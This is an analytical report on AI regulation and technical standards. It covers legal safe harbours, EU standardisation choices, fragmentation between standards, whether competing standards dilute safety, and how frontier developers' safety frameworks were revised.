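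Texas has a looser safe harbour. *H.B. No. 149*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers in an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". Unlike Colorado's 2024 law, the act sets no minimum strictness for the other framework, and it does not define who must recognise it.

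If an internal review found that one team had deliberately designed a company's recruitment software to reject women, the company could face a Texas penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation it could not cure. It could claim the state's defence for companies that follow recognised frameworks, even if its framework was undemanding, and a court would have to decide whether the framework counted. A large enough group of companies might be able to create a framework and then cite their own use of it as evidence that it is recognised.

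Texas companies have less incentive to search for a lenient framework because they can also escape liability for violations they discover through red teaming or user feedback, without following any framework. In any case, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation within that time and documents what it did. A company that wants protection may therefore spend less on testing its software than on searching for a lenient framework, which is good for the public.

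California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer can choose reports from the Frontier Model Forum over an SC 42 text, but outsiders can see and criticise the choice. The law offers no general defence for following a standard. For reporting serious incidents, however, California may designate a federal law or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's rules, if its requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter.

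| Law | Standards or frameworks it accepts | Test for alternatives | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (replaced) | AI RMF together with ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | At least substantially equivalent to the law, or designated by the attorney general | A defence, if it also cures the violation |
| Texas, 2025 | NIST's generative AI profile, or an alternative | National or international recognition | A defence for violations found in internal review |
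| California, 2025 | The developer explains which it uses | None for the safety framework; equivalence for federal incident reporting | No general defence |
| Colorado, 2026 | None | None | No defence |

### Why the EU chose CEN and CENELEC over ETSI

The EU recognises three European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission sent its request for AI standards to only CEN and CENELEC, although ETSI had run a group on the security of AI since 2019. Euractiv reported in December 2022 that ETSI would be left out.

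The Commission probably chose CEN and CENELEC over ETSI because of how ETSI makes decisions. Companies join ETSI directly, including companies from outside Europe, and larger companies have more weight in some votes. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing whole countries. In CEN and CENELEC, the national standards bodies vote, so a company has to work through a national committee. The Commission also had a practical reason to choose them, because their joint committee, JTC 21, had been working on AI since 2021 and had close links with SC 42.

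The EU changed the voting rules in the same month as the Euractiv report. Under Regulation 2022/2480, when the Commission requests a standard from any of the three organisations, only representatives of the national standards bodies can decide whether to accept the request, start a project, or adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. The rule has applied since July 2023, two months after the Commission made its first AI request.

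The rule removes one obvious advantage of large companies in ETSI. Because it covers only votes, these companies can still influence drafts through working groups and national committees, as they do in JTC 21.

The Commission was itself choosing a forum to get more public control. Hennessy and Mügge argue that how the EU can control a standards body depends on their relationship and on whether the EU grants the body authority or only enlists authority the body already has. The Commission can set terms for CEN and CENELEC because it gives their standards legal effect. It has much less leverage over ISO, whose standards people use worldwide whether or not the EU cites them.

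### Leniency, speed or expertise

To show that a developer sought out a lenient standard, a critic would need evidence that a stricter option was really available and that the developer chose the other because it demanded less. Most of the best-documented AI cases lack one of these two kinds of evidence.

Large technology companies reportedly pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, which comes closest to choosing a standard for its leniency. A stricter option was available, because JTC 21 could write its own text to match the law. But the companies may have wanted the lower cost of a single worldwide system as much as the leniency. The push failed because the Commission controlled which standard would count under the Act.

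The British government seems to have chosen ETSI for speed and reach. In January 2025 the UK published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI and said it would take the code to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025. The UK had used the same route before, for the security of household devices connected to the internet. No other body had a stricter text on the subject, so choosing ETSI did not help anyone avoid one.

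JTC 21 gave up the wider reach of joint ISO/IEC texts for two key standards, which is the opposite of the search for the most lenient body that critics fear. NIST's Zero Drafts show no sign of such a search yet either, since any standards body could take up the published texts.

Companies that choose AIUC-1 may want a certificate within weeks, or evidence about a particular product to show buyers. AIUC-1 includes test attacks, which make it stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in at least one respect. The greater danger is therefore that companies will choose a lenient auditor, rather than that they will choose AIUC-1 for its leniency.

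The White House Accord is harder to classify. The administration let six companies write their own minimum standards, the most lenient arrangement short of having no agreement. But the companies did not escape an existing requirement, because no standards body had finished a text on when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The administration could still have asked NIST to write a common minimum. The need for speed explains why it did not wait for SC 42, but does not fully explain why it gave the companies the final say over the content.

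| Choice | Was a stricter option available? | Most likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promote ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act | Yes, a new European text | Leniency, lower cost or both |
| The UK takes its AI security code to ETSI | No sign of one | Speed and reach |
| JTC 21 writes key standards without ISO/IEC | No, this was the stricter option | Fit with EU law |
| Companies buy AIUC-1 certificates | Depends on the requirement | Customers' demands and speed |
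| The White House lets companies set minimum standards | No finished text, but NIST could have written one | Speed and the companies' agreement |

An older dispute over office-document formats shows how a developer can use one forum to gain an advantage in another. Microsoft first took its format to Ecma International, an industry association. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC for a fast-track vote, so the national bodies received a finished text of about 6,000 pages. IBM's preferred format had also come from an industry consortium. Both camps started where they had allies and later sought the approval that governments would respect. A frontier developer could use the Publicly Available Specification route to do the same with a weak testing protocol.

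In no public AI case has a developer failed to weaken a clause in one standards body and then moved to another that left the clause out. This is only mild evidence that developers rarely shop for lenient bodies. Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a body, and a developer that chose a lenient one from the start would have no failed attempt to find. Developers have also had few strict requirements to avoid, because the most widely known frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, let them set their own limits. The incentive to seek leniency will grow if standards bodies set pass marks that some models would fail.

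## Fragmentation between standards

A developer that sells in several countries often has to follow more than one standard, because each market has its own. Fragmentation means that standards on the same matter overlap, conflict or leave gaps between them. People use the word for four situations that affect safety differently and need different remedies.

| Situation | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
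| Harmless overlap | Give the evidence prepared for one text to an auditor of the other. It passes with no new work except translation or formatting. | Two standards both ask for a record of faults and corrections. |
| Conflict | Try to describe one product, run in one way, that satisfies both texts. No such product exists. | One text requires a company to keep applicants' data for at least six months, and another requires it to delete the data after three. |
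| Difference in meaning | Replace the shared word with each text's definition and look for a case where the results differ. | "Risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 and in the AI Act |
| Gap | Name a harm and look for a clause in any of the texts that obliges somebody to act on it. There is none. | No standards body has set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a frontier model. |

Standards conflict less often than complaints suggest. If one standard allows a ten-point gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates and another allows five, software that meets the stricter limit satisfies both, though meeting it may be expensive.

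*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports a more serious case from interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. A legal-technology start-up said it struggled to reconcile lawyers' duty of secrecy with requirements to log what an AI system does. The company could not obey both rules if the logs had to contain clients' documents, but if it could record events without their content, it would only have a difficult engineering problem.

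A difference in meaning is the hardest of the four to notice because the two documents look consistent. An auditor may find a "risk assessment" in both files and not realise that the two assessments cover different questions.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. In a management-system standard, this chiefly means uncertainty about whether the organisation will meet its objectives. The AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which the Greek standards body ELOT has put online, defines harm as injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. A note adds that harm can be psychological, societal or economic.

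Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking software is considering a feature that ranks people with career gaps lower. It expects €2 million in extra sales and €100,000 in legal costs. The feature would keep 500 capable parents off shortlists every year. Measured against the company's financial objectives, the expected effect is a gain of €1.9 million. Under the AI Act's definition, the sales do not count, and the company has to consider how likely and severe the harm to the parents is. In the draft, the severity of harm to fundamental rights depends on factors such as how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, and whether it falls on children or others at disproportionate risk.

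ISO/IEC 42001 allows the company to treat the sales as a reason to accept the harm, though it does not require the company to ignore the parents.

The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the two systems' concept of risk and overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable. The ISO system helps an organisation manage its AI work according to its own policy, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk product complies with the law.

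Europe therefore had to write EN 18286. It is also writing a new risk management standard, prEN 18228, for a similar reason. SC 42 had already published guidance on the subject, ISO/IEC 23894, but Kilian and colleagues explain that this guidance defines risk differently from the Act and focuses on the organisation instead of the product.

The draft of EN 18286 adapts clauses from ISO/IEC 42001 on management's duties, policy and objectives, and copies its list of records about faults word for word. It also keeps some of that standard's meaning of "risk". One clause covers risks that the management system will not achieve its intended results, and another covers risks that the AI system poses to people. A note warns against confusing the two, but the draft's formal definition of risk fits only the clause about people.

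### One hiring system in three markets

Suppose the applicant-ranking software also has a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, and its developer sells the same system in the EU, the United States and China. These are the main documents it needs:

| Market | Documents |
|---|---|
| EU | Technical documentation, instructions for employers and a declaration of conformity, from 2 December 2027. EN 18286 can support the quality management system. Standards on risk, data, bias, logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity can support the rest once the Commission cites them. |
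| United States | Notices to applicants and procedures for correction and human review in Colorado, from 1 January 2027. An independent bias audit if employers use the software in New York City. Any certificates that customers demand, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2. |
| China | Test results and training-data checks under GB/T 45654 for the chatbot, if it is open to the public. An impact assessment under the personal-data law, because the software helps make automated decisions about people. |

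If the developer did not use the European standards, draft EN 18286 would require it to justify its own method and provide objective evidence that it meets each legal requirement. Evidence prepared for an American customer could help in Europe, but the developer would have to explain why it was sufficient.

Some of the evidence carries over from one market to another, and some does not:

| Evidence | Can the developer reuse it? |
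|---|---|
| System description and version history | Yes, after translation |
| Records of where the training data came from | Mostly, though China also requires an automated check of a sample |
| Security tests | Mostly, if the same version is on sale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Partly. The records behind it help with matters such as document control, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. |
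| Bias test results | Partly. The method carries over, but each market needs data on its own applicants. |
| Chatbot refusal test | Hardly at all |
| Decision that the remaining risk is acceptable | No, because the criteria differ |

New York's bias audit compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. In the earlier example, the software shortlisted 24% of women and 30% of men, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of discrimination, so the software would just meet the threshold. The AI Act contains no such threshold. The New York audit also uses American racial categories, which are of little use for measuring discrimination against minorities in Germany or China. The developer could reuse the program that calculates the ratio in those countries, but not the New York result.

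The Chinese refusal test is harder to reuse, because its questions reflect Chinese law and politics. The standard's list of harms begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A German employer could learn little from a high score about whether the chatbot treats applicants fairly. If an applicant asked about a banned political group, the Chinese standard might require the chatbot to refuse, while a European customer might require an accurate answer. The developer could meet both requirements only by selling two versions, and each would need its own tests.

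### What the cost figures measure

The organisations that Kilian and colleagues interviewed had between five and 4,000 employees and included the AI company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Providers expected compliance with the AI Act to take about €100,000 a year in staff costs and 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical-technology company estimated the cost of certification at more than €200,000, and legal-technology companies reported costs of €200,000–300,000 a year.

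Costs that do not vary with company size burden small companies most. A bill of €100,000 is €5,000 per employee in a company of 20 people, but €25 per employee in a company of 4,000. Most interviewees said complying with a single technical standard typically takes 12 months, even with outside help.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission a cost estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At that rate, a company with five such systems would pay about €119,000–202,000, which is close to the range from the interviews. The comparison is rough because the interviewees mostly gave yearly costs for a whole company. The estimate is also second-hand, so it deserves less weight than a figure taken directly from the Commission.

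The interviews have several limits as evidence on cost:

- The companies were largely predicting costs, since no harmonised standard for the AI Act existed in March 2025.
- A sample of 23 cannot represent all European developers, and companies that hope for lighter rules have a reason to give high figures.
- Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for a policy institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst.

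These interests do not make the figures false, and the paper discloses the positions on its first page. A more basic problem is that the figures measure the cost of complying with the AI Act, not the cost of fragmentation. A company would need compliance staff even if the whole world used one standard.

To isolate the cost of fragmentation, a researcher would have to compare what a developer spends to meet the present requirements in all three markets with what it would spend if all three accepted the same text. If the hiring developer spent €320,000 in the first case and €230,000 in the second, fragmentation would cost it €90,000. Kilian and colleagues do not make this comparison.

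They do offer some qualitative evidence. Healthcare companies said that differences between regulatory frameworks had already delayed their entry into the EU and made the United States more attractive as a first market. Other companies complained that EU countries interpreted similar requirements differently, and a financial-technology start-up recalled the same problem with an EU law on payments. A common text may therefore not prevent fragmentation, because authorities can interpret it differently.

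### China's committees and the Shanghai forum

China takes part in SC 42 and also writes its own standards. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), two national committees matter most. SAC/TC 28/SC 42 covers AI and follows the work of the international SC 42. SAC/TC 260 covers cybersecurity and follows the work of the ISO/IEC committee on information security. SAC/TC 260 also prepared GB/T 45654, the standard with the refusal test.

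AI standards can overlap within China as well as between China and other countries, because several Chinese bodies are involved in them. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the AI committee's secretariat. The committee's scope includes basic standards, risk management and trustworthiness, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. The market regulator, the internet regulator and the industry ministry all help to set policy. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* describes an industry alliance working with two of the other committees in April 2026.

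On 17 July 2026, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at a forum on AI standards hosted by CESI in Shanghai. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports that the visit strengthened exchanges with CESI and the Chinese AI committee. The discussions covered each side's regulatory framework, how their approaches might complement each other, and possible cooperation on governance and testing.

SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* reports that Hallensleben proposed an index that would rate an AI product for a particular use on about 20 indicators, instead of giving it a pass or fail. It also reports that CESI and a group of companies and public bodies, including Huawei and Baidu, released a set of benchmarks that they hope will lead countries to recognise one another's test results. CESI and its partners also published a model that extends ISO/IEC 42001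 with quantitative measures of how mature a company's use of AI is. BSI, CESI, the Russian Academy of Sciences and others launched guidelines on industrial robots and other AI with a physical body.

These contacts show that the two sides are willing to talk and Chinese bodies build on international texts as well as writing separate ones. But participants in Shanghai agreed only to explore mutual recognition of testing. Neither account describes an agreement to accept Chinese tests in Europe or European tests in China.

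### Mapping tables

A mapping table, or crosswalk, matches the clauses of one standard with those of another. The hiring developer could use one to find out which of its ISO/IEC 42001 records might support an EN 18286 audit. This saves work where the standards overlap, and an empty cell can reveal a requirement that one of them lacks. The table in the draft of EN 18286, for example, lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance. A company that had followed only the ISO standard would know to start with that clause.

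The same table pairs the two clauses on planning. Both deal with risk, but the standards define risk differently. A match between headings is not evidence that the same document would satisfy both clauses.

Mapping tables also become outdated. In October 2025, the draft's overview of related standards assigned logging, transparency and human oversight to part 1 of prEN 18229, and accuracy and robustness to part 2. By July 2026, logging, transparency and oversight each had a separate part, with transparency in part 2. The draft also mistakenly used the number prEN 18284 for both the standard on datasets and the one on conformity assessment.

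Anyone can publish a table that matches a set of controls to a law. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) matched 31 items from the Act to controls for companies that adopt AI. Saxton drafted the table with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewed it the next day. It lists 17 items as met directly, 13 as met in part and one as out of scope. Marking partial matches is good practice, but a buyer who heard only that the controls "map to the AI Act" would not know that 13 matches were partial. A useful table would also state what extra evidence each partial match needs.

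### Joint drafting

Committees can prevent some differences between standards by writing them together. Europe's list of supporting standards still includes joint ISO/IEC texts on logging and on measuring the accuracy of language systems. Kilian and colleagues report that European legal requirements received specific attention in another joint project, on transparency. An international committee can therefore accommodate a regional law if it knows the requirements early enough.

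Joint drafting works better when participants disagree about how to measure something than when they disagree about what to protect. Engineers from Europe and China could agree on a time format for logs, even if their governments disagreed about who may read them. If they tried to agree on acceptable answers to political questions, they would probably hide their disagreement in a vague clause that each side could interpret in its own way.

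### Mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts certain checks carried out by the other side's laboratories or certifiers, even if their rules differ. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998 for products including telecommunications equipment. It allows an American laboratory to test equipment against European requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second laboratory but must still meet both sets of rules.

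The AI Act allows for similar agreements, under which bodies outside the EU could carry out its third-party assessments. Such an agreement would be of limited help to the hiring developer, because the Act generally lets providers of hiring software assess themselves without an outside certifier. It would be more useful for AI in products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

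Countries could go further and treat each other's standards as equivalent. If the EU did this with the Chinese chatbot standard, a high refusal score could count as evidence of compliance in Europe even though it measured something other than what EU rules require. Recognising a laboratory's competence is much safer, because countries have to trust the laboratory's work but don't have to agree on which harms matter. They would still need access to the laboratory's methods and the right to repeat its tests.

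### Joint testing by government institutes

In November 2024, government AI institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared results, as part of work for a new international network of such institutes. They found that small differences in method could change the scores.

Joint testing can uncover differences that a mapping table would miss, since two tests with the same name can work differently in practice. If one institute found that a model blocks 83% of dangerous requests and another found 71%, they might discover that one of them translated the questions badly or that they graded partial refusals differently. They could then correct the test before a standards body turned it into a requirement.

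The institutes do not write binding standards, and their network has focused on general-purpose models, so it offers little direct help with hiring software. Its founding members did not include China, one of the countries with the most advanced models.

### The case for divergence

Different standards let societies protect different values. One country might accept slightly less accurate hiring software in return for more equal shortlisting rates, and another might not. A single worldwide limit would either force at least one of them to accept a choice its voters had rejected or have to be loose enough for both. For the same reason, the EU had good grounds to reject an ISO definition that did not protect what its legislators had decided to protect.

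Differences between standards can also expose errors. SC 42's broad definition of risk went unchallenged until a European committee tried to use it to support a law. They also let regulators compare approaches. If developers learned to pass China's refusal test without making their chatbots safer, Europe could see the problem before adopting a similar test.

Using different tests in different markets might catch more faults than using the same test everywhere. If one test catches 70% of serious faults and three markets all use it, together they catch only 70%. If they use three independent tests that each catch 70%, the chance that a fault escapes all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so together they catch about 97%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real tests miss some of the same faults. It also depends on the developer fixing a fault in every market, not only the one where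 it was found.

Appeals to values cannot justify every difference between standards. A government can describe censorship or protection of its own industry as a national value, and some differences, such as the format for version numbers, involve no moral question. The hiring developer should be able to calculate shortlisting rates in the same way everywhere, while each legislature decides how large a gap to allow. Agreeing on a single definition of "risk" is harder, because the definition already determines whose losses count.

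## Whether more standards strengthen or dilute safety requirements

A new standard dilutes safety requirements only if it reduces overall protection. It can reach developers that followed no standard before, but it can also draw others away from a stricter one. Because both can happen at once, counting standards is a poor way to judge how well they protect people.

### Three measures of strength

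The strength of a set of standards depends on three things:

- what the text demands, measured by how much harm a developer prevents by following it
- coverage, the share of developers that follow it
- detection, the probability that someone finds a breach

Detection matters because a company can claim to follow a standard and ignore part of it. Suppose skipping a test saves a company $100,000, and getting caught would cost it $1 million in fines and lost sales. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of skipping the test is $50,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. With a 20% chance, the expected cost is $200,000, and the company would run the test.

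A simple formula combines the three measures. Each standard reduces total harm by

c × d × k

Here *c* is the share of developers the standard covers, *d* is the cut in harm at a developer that fully complies, and *k* is the share of that cut that developers achieve, which rises with detection. If a standard covers half of all developers, full compliance would cut a developer's harm by 40%, and developers achieve three-quarters of that cut, total harm falls by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 15%.

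A standard can do well on one measure and badly on another. The top grade of the AILuminate benchmark was so demanding that no model had reached it at launch. Gujarat set strict pollution limits, but auditors hid most of the breaches. AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

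### The dilution argument

The argument that more standards mean less safety has four premises:

1. Developers can choose which standard to follow.
2. They choose the cheapest one that buyers and regulators accept.
3. Buyers and regulators cannot tell strict standards from lax ones.
4. Nothing makes the owners of lax standards tighten them.

Suppose one bias standard for applicant-ranking software requires tests on real applications and costs €200,000 to meet, while another requires only a written policy and costs €20,000. If employers treat the two certificates as equal, a provider that pays for the tests gains no extra customers and has to recover another €180,000 through its prices. Providers will move to the cheaper standard, and the owner of the stricter one will then have to relax it or it will fall out of use.

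Better-informed buyers would not always prevent this. Buyers may knowingly accept a weak certificate if other people bear the harm, as in the model of lenient certifiers.

### The argument for upward pressure

Supporters of competing standards accept that developers can choose between them and like to save money. But they argue that people can tell the standards apart and that weak ones can be raised. On their account, a strict standard shows what is feasible, and a campaign group or journalist then compares it with the lax one and publishes the differences. Large customers ask why their suppliers use the weaker standard, and its owner adds requirements to keep it acceptable. Developers still choose the cheapest accepted standard, but they now have to meet more requirements to comply with it.

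This requires a strict standard that lasts long enough for others to be compared with it, someone with the time and access to compare them, and buyers or authorities that act on the result. If employers did not care how their software treated applicants, a table showing the weaknesses of the €20,000 standard would change nothing.

A government can also remove developers' choice by giving legal effect to only one standard, as the EU does with harmonised standards. And the dilution argument's conclusion does not follow from its four premises, because developers that would otherwise have followed no standard may adopt a lax one.

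### When a lax standard reduces harm

Suppose all developers initially cause the same amount of harm and fully follow any standard they adopt. If 30% of them adopt a strict standard that cuts the harm each causes by 60%, total harm falls by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%.

A lax standard that cuts a developer's harm by 20% then becomes available. Forty percent of the developers that had no standard adopt it. They make up 28% of all developers, so total harm falls by another 5.6 percentage points. But some developers switch to it from the strict standard, and each of them now cuts its harm by 20% instead of 60%.

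| Share of strict adopters that switch | From those that stay | From those that switch | From new adopters | Total fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0% | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| One-third | 12% | 2% | 5.6% | 19.6% |
| Half | 9% | 3% | 5.6% | 17.6% |
| All | 0% | 6% | 5.6% | 11.6% |

The lax standard increases protection if a third of the strict adopters switch to it and reduces it if half do. The break-even point is about 47%, where the loss from switching (0.30 × 0.47 × 0.40) equals the 5.6 points gained from new adopters. In every row, the share of developers with some standard rises from 30% to 58%, so an industry association could truthfully announce that adoption had almost doubled even if protection had fallen.

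The other two measures can change the result. If weak checks let adopters of the lax standard deliver a cut of only 10%, the break-even point would fall to about 19%. If public comparison raised the lax standard's requirement to a 30% cut, total harm would fall by 21.9% even if half of the strict adopters switched. So whether competition between standards helps depends on how many developers switch, how many new ones join and whether the weaker text improves. Older industries provide some evidence on all three.

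### Forest certification

*Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) describes how environmental groups promoted labels for well-managed forests after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Rio summit in 1992. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting weight, so forest companies cannot outvote the others. The American paper industry soon started its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and European forest owners created another, now called PEFC.

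In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom compared how the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) fared in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. It did best with companies that exported to customers who wanted its label, and struggled where many small landowners could unite behind a scheme of their own. Competing industry schemes adopted some of the FSC's features. The FSC, in turn, relaxed some rules to attract producers, including the rule on how much certified wood a labelled product had to contain.

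Christine Overdevest's *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) followed the American rivalry over time and found that standards rose. Environmental groups and retailers kept publicly comparing the SFI with the FSC. In response, the SFI, which had begun with companies reporting on themselves, added independent audits and brought outsiders onto its board. By the measures above, its text became more demanding and detection improved.

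This is good evidence that a weak standard can improve under pressure, but weaker evidence that rivalry alone caused the improvement, because activists were also picketing shops and threatening boycotts. Both studies compared rules and the support for them, not the condition of the forests. They also can't show whether, if the FSC had had no rivals, more owners would have joined it or stayed out of certification altogether. PEFC and the schemes it endorses, including the SFI, now cover much more forest than the FSC, whose overall growth had stalled by the early 2020s.

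### Coffee labels

*Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation* (Turcotte, Reinecke and den Hond, 2013) found that the number of standards differs considerably between the coffee, forestry and textile industries, so evidence from one industry may not apply to another.

Coffee has had an unusually large number of labels, including Fairtrade, organic, Rainforest Alliance, UTZ and 4C, a basic code that large roasters supported. In their case study *The Emergence of a Standards Market* (2012), Juliane Reinecke, Stephan Manning and Oliver von Hagen examined how the labels' owners competed and cooperated. They found that the owners moved towards similar basic requirements, but each kept something distinct to offer buyers. Fairtrade, for example, guarantees farmers a minimum price.

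Convergence of this kind can produce a common minimum without making the strictest standards any stricter. If ten AI standards all came to require a written risk assessment, the weakest would have improved, but none would necessarily have set a limit on acceptable risk. The coffee study also concerned the owners of standards more than the farms, so it cannot show how many growers moved from a demanding label to an easier one, and whether protection rises or falls depends on that number.

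### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for it. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market for corporate ratings. Then a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor, gaining more business in some industries than in others. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used this difference to compare the two older agencies' ratings where competition was strong and where it was weak.

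As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies gave more favourable ratings. Those ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, which suggests that the agencies had become more lenient, not that borrowers had become safer.

Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this result in 2015. They argued that the industries where Fitch had a larger market share differed in other ways, and found no link between its share and higher ratings once they accounted for those differences. In the insurance market, when Standard & Poor's began to rate insurers that only A.M. Best had rated before, it set stricter requirements than A.M. Best for an equivalent grade, according to a 2012 study by Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips. The better insurers in each of A.M. Best's grades paid for the second rating to distinguish themselves from the rest.

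Forestry was different partly because environmental groups read the SFI's rules and complained about them publicly. Investors saw only a letter grade, which looked the same whether the agency had been careful or generous, and many financial regulations accepted any recognised agency's grade. The dilution argument is most plausible under these conditions. The insurers' example shows that a strict standard can still attract customers if it lets good companies prove they are better than the rest.

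### How companies' safety frameworks changed

Frontier developers' published safety frameworks are AI's closest equivalent to competing labels, although each developer writes its own. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development too. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them that year.

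Changes to what the frameworks require have been less encouraging. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven companies, 11 of them from 2025 or 2026. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The revisions also added 173 commitments.

| Company and revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
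|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, three revisions from August 2025 to June 2026 | 42 | 23 | 22 |

The 75% figure leaves out additions. If additions count as improvements, about 48% of all the changes weakened commitments and 52% strengthened them. Neither figure is weighted by importance, and one lost promise to stop training could matter more than ten new promises to write reports. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, though the share is still 70% without those cases. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Zhu published the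 passages and codes, so others can check them.

Individual clauses are easier to judge than totals:

- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI development, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates".
- Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It must still show that the safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
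- xAI had accepted a model for release only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this limit with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable.
- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now does so at least every 12 months, "to align with regulatory obligations".

Microsoft's explanation suggests one way a public rule can weaken a private one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. If Microsoft meant this obligation, it loosened a stricter voluntary promise to match a legal minimum.

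Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company that appears to have weakened a commitment may have learned that the commitment was badly designed, or may have changed its public text without changing its practice. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell such cases from real weakening if the company publishes no explanation.

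Companies often explain their revisions incompletely. Zhu compared the revisions with the companies' own accounts of what had changed, where they published one. Those accounts omitted 30% of the material changes, and for another 34% they named only the general subject or left out the direction of the change. xAI published no accounts. Pressure to strengthen requirements depends on comparison, and a customer or campaigner who relies on the company's summary will miss much of what changed.

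### Clauses that refer to rivals

Several frameworks allow a developer to lower its safeguards because of what its competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause in particular.

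Other companies had similar provisions. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Google DeepMind's framework compared a model's abilities with what was already widely available. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

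Suppose three developers each block 99% of dangerous biology requests. The third then releases a model that blocks only 80%. If the other two have clauses like OpenAI's, each might drop to 85% and still be more protective than the third. If the third later fell to 60%, they could lower theirs again. The least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all three, without any committee approving it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

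Defenders of such clauses argue that fixed limits can put careful companies at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company that withholds it prevents little harm and may lose customers to a careless competitor. This argument is plausible when the two companies' models are equally capable, but much less so when the more careful company has the better model or its safeguards protect against something the rival's model cannot do.

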